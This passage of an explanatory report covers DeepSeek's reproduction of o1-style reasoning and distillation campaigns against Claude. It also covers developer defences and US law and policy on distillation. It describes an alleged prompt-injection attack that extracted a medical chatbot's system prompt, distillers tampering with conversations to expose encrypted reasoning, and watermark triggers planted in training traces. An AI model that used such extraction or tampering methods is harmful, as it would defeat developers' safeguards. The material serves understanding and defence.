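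R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, counts this as an open model surpassing o1. That slightly overstates the result, because o1 still led by 75.7% to 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science.

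DeepSeek may not have rediscovered all of this without help. OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning traces, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* But a model has to learn from its own attempts during large-scale reinforcement learning, as Interconnects also explains, so another model's traces couldn't have replaced that stage. Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. On the same day as R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model that used a similar method, and it seems unlikely that both companies arrived at it mainly by copying.

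Four months also understates the length of the search. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, well before o1 came out, so it already had an important part of the method. From o1's release in September, it learned that pushing reinforcement learning much further would be worthwhile.

### Why it helps to know that something works

A laboratory that doesn't know whether a method exists may give up after a few failures, or never get the computing power to start. Once a competitor is selling a product that shows a method exists, managers have a reason to keep funding the search. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had the same advantage, since they already knew that a nuclear bomb could be built.

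Hints shorten the search further. Suppose a team has ten possible methods and knows that exactly one works. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it will need 5.5 attempts on average. If a competitor's announcement rules out seven, the average falls to two. OpenAI's few sentences about reinforcement learning and thinking time probably ruled out many possibilities, though plenty of people still guessed wrong about the details.

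DeepSeek's paper narrowed the range of methods others had to try. Its section on failed experiments covered step-by-step grading and tree search, which hadn't worked well. Within days, a team at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned an arithmetic game, for less than $30 in computing costs. This confirmed the principle, but the model was far less capable than R1.

Matching DeepSeek's results was harder. In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that its first attempt with DeepSeek's published algorithm scored only 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had scored 47% with the same 32-billion-weight starting model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. It devised several fixes, reached 50%, and published its code and data under the name DAPO.

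One of those fixes follows from the formula above, but nobody could have found it by looking at the model's answers. If all the attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team made its program skip such problems and draw new ones until each batch was full. In the team's tests, this raised the model's score from 42% to 50%.

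### What stayed hidden

The reproductions yielded a working recipe, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely it matches o1's. DeepSeek didn't release its training problems, dataset or full training code either. In January 2025 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing pieces. More recent releases have similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

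Mathematics was also a fairly easy case, because a program can check the answer. For long office tasks or research, developers have to build realistic practice environments and graders that can tell good work from work that merely looks good. An outsider who sees a model do such tasks well knows that somebody has built these, but still has to repeat most of the work.

Developers can also keep a model internal, so that rivals can't query it and may not even know there is something to look for. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for internal use was to preserve a competitive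 advantage.

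## How does distillation copy a model, and can firms stop it?

A company that sells access to a model gives rivals a chance to distil it. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student".

Developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts this as legitimate. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

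### Matching probabilities and copying text

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the student's developer can see all these probabilities, it can train the student to match them. Training reduces this measure of error, called the loss:

L = −Σ p<sub>teacher</sub>(w) × log p<sub>student</sub>(w)

The sum runs over every token w that could come next. Suppose there are only three, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.89. It reaches its minimum, about 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible token, including the less likely ones.

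Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described this kind of distillation in 2015. Outsiders can't do it with a closed model, as Interconnects points out, because the API doesn't give them the probabilities. They have only the text the teacher wrote, so they train the student to make that text more likely. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the loss for this version, which for a single answer is:

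L = −Σ log p<sub>student</sub>(r<sub>t</sub>)

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and the student calculates its probability from the question and the tokens before it. In the example, the loss at that position is 0.69 if the teacher wrote the first token and 1.61 if it wrote the third. One answer reveals only which token the teacher picked that time, but over many answers to the same question, the teacher would write the first token about 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, and the average loss would again be 0.89. Text can therefore teach the student the same thing as the probabilities, but the distiller has to collect far more of it.

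### Why the working is worth more than the answer

A student model that sees only the final answer to a hard problem, such as 42, learns little about solving the next one. A reasoning trace also shows how the teacher model broke the problem down, what it tried and where it corrected itself.

Anthropic compared training on full reasoning traces with training on summaries of them, using SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports its progress against distillation") (Xu, 2026), a student model scored 80.4% when trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 71.8% when trained on summaries. The student failed about 44% more tasks with summaries, but still did well. Part of both scores must come from what the student could do before it was trained on Claude's output.

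A teacher can also grade the student's work, which helps most when no simple program can, as with a research plan or a legal memo. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher, a strong model, scores them against a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer should contain. Reinforcement learning then trains the student on those scores. This gives an outsider a grader without the work of building one, although the student will also learn to give bad answers that the teacher mistakenly scores highly.

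### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models to train its next generation of models, as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). According to The News, OpenAI also said in the letter that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions and hidden where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond.

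Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, later told the same committee that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. That overstates the role of distillation, which couldn't have replaced R1's reinforcement learning.

Anthropic published more detail on 23 February, accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is a request and its answer). It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

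The companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot also wanted data analysis, computer vision and help building agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek collected reasoning on many kinds of tasks and used Claude as a grader. It also had Claude write versions of politically sensitive answers that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics.

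Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence" based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and the computers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic also traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

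The MiniMax case is especially informative because Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the records behind it. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it accused and used the disclosure to argue for controls on chip exports. In September 2026, American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including all three that Anthropic had named. The agencies may have relied partly on the American developers' data. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms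 of Model Distillation* (2026).

### The campaigns grew

Anthropic's later figures were larger than those from February. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

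| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover very different periods, so the daily averages are a fairer comparison. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in about four hours. The periods covered by the Alibaba figures in the letter and the September report overlap by several weeks, so the figures can't be added.

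Some of the traffic came from the laboratories' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, then saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot also showed its customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, including an engineer's work for a large Chinese state-owned company, along with passwords and internal code. Those customers apparently did not know that an American company was receiving their data.

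SenseTime got some of its training material by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Several laboratories also used Claude to help with their research. Alibaba used it to help build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and filter training data. Such help can improve a rival's model as much as distillation does, though it is not distillation in the strict sense.

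### Evidence from Chinese papers

A Reuters investigation in November 2026 found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), so the finding didn't depend on the American companies' records.

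In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training one of Alibaba's Qwen models further on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers including staff of the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

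These papers are strong evidence that the practice is common, since the researchers described it themselves. They are weaker evidence about secret campaigns, because researchers who used fraudulent accounts would be unlikely to say so in a paper. In government documents, officials encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not tell companies to distil American models.

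### How much can 16 million exchanges teach?

Anthropic gave the number of exchanges in February but not their length. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

That is about 0.2% of the size of a 15-trillion-token pretraining dataset, far too little to give a model its broad knowledge of language and the world.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped develop the open model Olmo 3, assumes much longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. He compares this with the roughly 20 billion tokens of example answers used in Olmo 3's post-training, and thinks ten times that amount would be reasonable. The exchanges could therefore make up an entire post-training dataset, though they would hardly matter in pretraining.

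Token counts are a crude measure. A grade may take only a few tokens and still improve a thousand-token attempt. But in a long coding task, each new request may repeat most of the earlier conversation, so much of the text adds nothing new.

Distillation is most useful to a laboratory that already has a good pretrained model but lacks examples of a particular skill. Distillation can supply demonstrations of tool use, worked solutions, practice tasks and grades, but not the chips to run the student's own reinforcement learning. It also doesn't reveal how the teacher's developer built its data or graders. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested small models and found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than distillation in almost every case, though using both worked best.

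### Does distillation explain China's progress?

Anthropic claimed in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

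Lambert is also sceptical. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He thought MiniMax's and Moonshot's use was large enough to help, but doubted that it was crucial even to their post-training. Copying a teacher is a research problem, since researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers made the student worse. He also thinks people misunderstand part of distillation's appeal, which is that a laboratory that can't buy enough chips can in effect rent computing power by paying for answers from a model running on someone else's.

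He wrote this before the summer campaigns, and his argument about DeepSeek no longer holds at 860,000 exchanges a day, though his broader point about reinforcement learning still does. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve a student model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That may well be true for coding and tool use, but improvement in a skill doesn't explain how a whole laboratory caught up.

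ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, accepting that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance isn't among the companies Anthropic has named. If the report is accurate, a Chinese laboratory can build strong models without distilling its rivals' models. The slowdown ByteDance expected fits the view that distillation mainly shortens a follower's delay. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saves.

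A student model isn't always worse than its teacher. Lambert recalls that a middle-sized Claude model once outperformed Anthropic's largest released one, partly because Anthropic had distilled the smaller model so well. A rival that combined copied data with good methods of its own could in principle build a better model than the one it copied.

### Checking accounts and watching traffic

A developer can try to keep distillers from getting an account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the programmes for students, start-ups and security researchers, which distillers often exploited. It also shares signs of suspicious activity with other laboratories and cloud companies.

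Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because resellers open new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and act against all of them together.

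Traffic classifiers are programs that look for the pattern of a distillation campaign, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all about the same narrow skill. A single one of these requests, such as one for help with data analysis, looks innocent. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect requests intended to expose Claude's reasoning. According to Xu, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

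The classifiers sometimes block honest customers. Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but on a service with 100 million honest requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would block 100,000 of them. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, including honest requests blocked by mistake, so that repeated attempts cost distillers money.

### Hiding the reasoning

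OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the start. Google first showed Gemini's and then hid them, probably because it feared distillation, even though outside researchers had begun using them. Claude's users, too, now see only summaries of its reasoning.

Summaries make copying less effective, as the fall from 80.4% to 71.8% suggests, but they also give users less to check in a model's work and may mislead them. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that summaries can leave out important steps or introduce statements that weren't in the original.

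A program that holds a long conversation with Claude has to send the earlier reasoning back with each new request so that Claude can continue from it. The API encrypts this reasoning, but distillers found they could expose it by tampering with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic responded with a rule it calls preserved thinking, under which the system checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages as before. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let it continue without the old reasoning.

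Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that for Claude Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, the rule covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because most of the abuse comes from new accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers everyone. On several of these models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it, so harvested conversations are less useful to a distiller after a ban.

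Honest developers may edit a conversation to shorten old messages and save money, or to add a tool halfway through a task. Anthropic offers new features for both, but developers have to change their programs to use them. If they drop the old reasoning instead, Claude may write many more tokens to compensate, which the customer pays for. Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, handle the change automatically.

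Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the company also said the number of reasoning tokens extracted was now "10 to 100 times lower". The two figures almost certainly describe the same result, since tenfold and hundredfold falls are cuts of 90% and 99%.

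The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so it may miss distillers that look like ordinary customers. Companies may also need less data than they once took. Still, a 90% cut in extraction would force a laboratory that needs millions of examples to spend more time and money getting them.

Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests, which would have involved trillions of tokens. Other companies may be less willing to turn away paying customers, and if they do nothing, distillers can use their models as teachers instead. When Claude Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's efforts to collect examples of computer-security work, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which Zhipu's employees thought had weaker protection.

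### Answers that teach a student less

A developer could also show the full reasoning but alter it so that a student model learns less from it. The user should still get the right answer and an explanation that makes sense.

Savani and colleagues proposed an early version in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. It makes the teacher favour plausible tokens that would harm a stand-in student trained on them. When Javaheri and colleagues tried the method at three strengths, the teacher's performance fell by 10%, 30% and 86%, and they thought even the smallest loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the method can also produce reasoning that switches languages halfway through or contains meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is correct. Distillers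 could learn to spot such text and discard it.

Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite the first model's finished reasoning. They used a program to try many instructions for the rewriter, train stand-in student models on the results, and keep the instructions that most harmed those students' performance. On two sets of mathematics problems, students trained on the rewritten traces got fewer than 20% of the answers right. The method reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger reductions for stronger students than for weaker ones.

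The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the easier set and 22% on the harder one, because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion weights, about 17 times as many as the teacher's 7 billion. A leading laboratory would struggle to get the same gain, because it has no model that much better than the one it sells, and if it did, customers would want to buy that one. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer, and its customers would wait longer.

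Later methods try to reduce these drawbacks. Dao and colleagues trained a small addition to the teacher that changes its choice of words, so no second model has to run while the teacher writes, and the developer can adjust the strength of the effect. Hartman and colleagues delete a few influential sentences from the finished trace, mostly ones where the model plans or checks itself, and leave the answer unchanged. They had first confirmed that distillation makes students depend more on the same sentences as the teacher. On mathematics problems, the overlap between the five sentences that mattered most to each model rose from 0.33 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the deleted sentences may be the ones a user needs to see how the model checked its work.

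*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a method that settles the answer first and then makes the reasoning harder to follow. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the teacher's reasoning style, because earlier research found that much of a student's improvement comes from copying that style. Both methods are meant to keep the text natural with little extra computing.

Most published tests of these methods use small models and problems with a single correct answer, so it isn't clear how well the methods would protect a leading model on long coding tasks. Javaheri and colleagues also found that such defences weaken when the distiller trains the student further.

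Some defences are meant to prove copying instead of preventing it. Ma and colleagues also used their rewriter to plant a watermark, an unusual association between a trigger phrase and a response, in 10% of a teacher's traces. A student that trains on them learns the association, and the owner can test for it by asking the student a few questions. Five questions revealed the watermark in all 100 trials with a student of 8 billion weights, and produced no false alarms with a model that hadn't learned from the teacher. With a smaller student, five questions revealed the watermark in only 55% of trials, but twenty revealed it in 99%. A watermark could help an owner prove where a rival's training data came from, though that might not be enough to win a lawsuit.

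Secretly altering answers can also damage customers' trust. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for an invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and promised to tell users whenever it intervened (Willison, 2026). Even openly announced defences are limited, because the final answer has to remain useful. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and a distiller can learn from those steps.

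Withholding a model altogether still works best. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Lambert thinks some companies might eventually offer their best models only inside their own products, but he doesn't expect a leading laboratory to give up its API soon. A determined user could still save the answers an app shows.

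## Is distillation illegal, and what have governments done about it?

No American court had published a decision directly on distillation by May 2026, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026). A distiller's best defence is that it used only answers the developer sold to it. Its legal position is weaker on how it got the account and what it agreed to when it signed up.

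### Are a model's answers secret?

To win a trade secret claim, the developer must show that the distiller used improper means to acquire secret information. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, thinks current law is very unlikely to support such a claim, mainly because anyone with an account can get the model's answers, so they aren't secret. The weights and training code are secret, but a distiller never sees them.

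Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, describes a way round this objection. The secret might be everything the model has learned, which cost billions of dollars to produce and which the owner releases only one answer at a time. Her main precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an Eleventh Circuit case in which the defendants' program collected more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days. The court accepted that no single quote was a secret, but held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the database behind them. It compared the program to the photographers' aeroplane in the DuPont case.

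The distillation campaigns are large enough for the comparison, but Compulife had a database, and a program that collected enough quotes would have copied part of it. A language model composes its answers on request, and a distiller who collects them doesn't get the weights. Sokhansanj adds that the insurance case also involved allegations of copied software code. The court's reasoning also fits an API badly, because the court assumed that Compulife had invited people, not robots, to ask for quotes, whereas developers sell API access so that programs can send requests.

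A developer has a better claim if it tried to hide what the distiller obtained. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full private reasoning traces, but that there was no evidence that they could. Anthropic has since described how distillers exposed Claude's encrypted reasoning by tampering with conversations. A company that encrypts its model's reasoning and shows customers only summaries has tried to keep that reasoning secret. By Sokhansanj's test, a claim over those traces might succeed even if a claim over ordinary answers would fail.

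### Do false accounts and broken terms count as improper means?

Misrepresentation is on the statutory list of improper means, and a laboratory that uses thousands of accounts under false names has surely misrepresented something. But public information isn't a trade secret, even if someone lies to get it. A publisher would have no trade secret claim against someone who gave a false name to buy a published book.

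The law is less clear about a distiller that uses its own name, pays its bills and breaks only the terms of service. American law generally lets customers study a product they have bought, but Tishler thinks the terms may change that. OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic has similar restrictions. In her view, someone who accepts such terms and then distills the model is breaking a contract, unlike a stranger who takes a product apart. She calls the question open but can easily imagine a court finding misappropriation. Some American courts and the EU's directive already lean toward that conclusion.

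Sokhansanj objects that if every breach of terms is theft, theft has no limit. A company could outlaw almost any study of its product by adding a sentence to terms that few customers read. His objection is persuasive for ordinary answers, because neither breaking a promise nor giving a false name makes those answers secret. Tishler's argument works only if a court first accepts that what the model has learned is a secret and that the distiller acquired it.

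Distillation could also be difficult to prove. Developers often use other companies' models for validation, checking their own model's answers against the other model's. Like distillation, this involves sending many structured questions and saving the replies. Tishler asks how a developer would prove that a rival trained on the replies instead of just comparing scores. A watermark that survives in the student model, like the one Ma and colleagues tested, might help.

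A start-up that builds its product on a distilled open-weight model could also be liable if it had reason to know that the model came from a stolen secret, even though it had no part in the distillation. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). If a court decided that Moonshot had taken a trade secret, companies that adopted Kimi K3 after the accusation would find it harder to claim they had no reason to know.

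### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

A lawsuit in Massachusetts might have answered some of these questions. On 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence, an American company whose chatbot answers medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence allowed members of the public two questions a week, while medical professionals who gave their licence number could ask as many as they liked. According to the complaint, as summarised in Hrdy's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Pathway used another person's medical identification number to pose as a professional. It then allegedly made the chatbot reveal its system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer gives a model to guide its answers. Pathway allegedly did this through prompt injection, meaning requests written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. OpenEvidence alleged dozens of these attacks over many months.

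Hrdy expected the case to look very strong at first, partly because of the borrowed identity. But she wondered whether a system prompt is valuable because it is secret, and whether a few well-chosen questions would easily reveal it. She also doubted that mass-market terms of use place customers under a duty of confidentiality. Pathway (2025) asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret and that the federal computer fraud law doesn't apply to public websites.

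OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, before a decision on the merits, after Doximity bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, which it was already suing. Soon afterwards it settled a similar case against a third company, Veracity Health. The Doximity suit was still going in late November 2025, when two rivals told the judge that OpenEvidence was using the courts to harass competitors (Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*).

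A ruling in favor of OpenEvidence might not have helped developers much against distillation. Trade secret law fits a system prompt, which is a single text that the developer hides, much better than it fits millions of answers that the developer sells.

### Copyright, contracts and computer fraud

A copyright claim would require the distiller to have copied something the developer owns. Distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and Sokhansanj explains that the model's answers don't support a claim either. An AI system can't be an author, so its output has copyright protection only if a human contributed enough to it, and that human would more often be the customer than the developer. Sokhansanj also thinks it would be bad policy to give developers ownership of outputs, since developers could then control what people do with text the developers didn't write. Training on answers doesn't by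 itself use a patented method, so patents don't help the developer, and the leading laboratories haven't claimed otherwise.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, but a company that bought its access from a reseller, or bought records of other people's conversations, may never have accepted the developer's terms. The developer would also need to show how much it lost and then collect the money. ASML's experience with its former engineer in Beijing suggests that collecting may be harder than winning in court.

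Suing would be more practical when both companies are American. In 2026, under cross-examination in his case against OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. If that broke OpenAI's terms, OpenAI could sue xAI in an American court.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person exceeds their access by entering a part of the system that is closed to them, and that their reason for wanting the information is irrelevant. A customer who pays for a model's answers and uses them for a forbidden purpose is therefore probably not committing computer fraud.

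The case is stronger if the developer has closed the distiller's account and the distiller comes back under another name. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The case against a distiller with a false account is less clear, because it gets only answers that any other customer could buy. But unlike in an ordinary breach of terms, the developer has told it to stay out. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising legal route, because it punishes the deception without making the model's answers anyone's property. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee also concludes that the outcome depends on how the distiller got access and which limits applied.

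### What the White House promised

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's safeguards (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026)). The government promised to tell American developers who was distilling their models and how, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The memorandum imposed no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

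Developers could catch distillers more easily if they shared details of suspicious accounts, but competitors that exchange information may break antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had shared only limited information by April because its members weren't sure what was legal. A Just Security article proposes that the antitrust agencies declare such sharing lawful, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Sokhansanj, who is much more sceptical about punishing distillation, supports the same change.

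In June, the president issued a memorandum telling senior officials, including the defence secretary, to help companies protect their models from theft and copying, according to GovExec (2026). Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports that American security agencies called the distillers' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" in their September advisory.

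### A public list of attackers

A bill in Congress would go further than the White House has. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. It would create a legal category that current law lacks, the "model extraction attack". The bill defines this as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission, to build or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that specifically forbid it. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the requests, or from their timing relative to another model's development. That would make it much easier to act against a distiller that claimed it was only validating its model.

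The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish their names. A committee of officials would have to vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that Americans need a licence to export to. The president could also freeze the attackers' American property. As introduced, the bill requires the vote only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 wouldn't trigger it.

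Under the bill, any foreign company that carries out a model extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern", whether it is based in China, France or Canada, but an American company doesn't. The bill therefore wouldn't cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, but a French start-up that did the same thing in breach of OpenAI's terms could be put on a public list of attackers. The bill would also give American developers the unusual power to change what counts as an attack by editing their terms.

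The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, which would cover five full-time employees and their operating expenses. It expected the penalties to affect very few people and companies. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it.

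Supporters and critics disagree about whether the penalties would change behaviour. Just Security likes that the sanctions are optional, because the government could offer to withhold them if a laboratory stopped distilling and closed its false accounts. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions would be better at punishing distillation than at stopping it. Sanctions could also hurt American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and freezing a Chinese laboratory's property could cause legal trouble for American businesses that use its open-weight models.

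A second, milder bill has sponsors from both parties. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation, and would bring companies together to discuss cyber defence, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), published on 22 October. One sponsor complained that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American developers and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

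### Accusations without sanctions

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had spent seven months on it and had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese ones. They recommended sharing more information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising illicit extraction.

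The report's finding about China's progress goes further than the public evidence supports. The committees held classified briefings, which outsiders can't check, and consulted leading AI developers, which have a commercial interest in what the committees conclude. The foreword also cites the September advisory, so the report partly restates earlier accusations. It is better evidence of what Congress may do next than of how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories.

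The recommendation to impose costs reflects how little the government had done by then. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Distillation can't have been the only reason for that plan, because CXMT makes memory chips.

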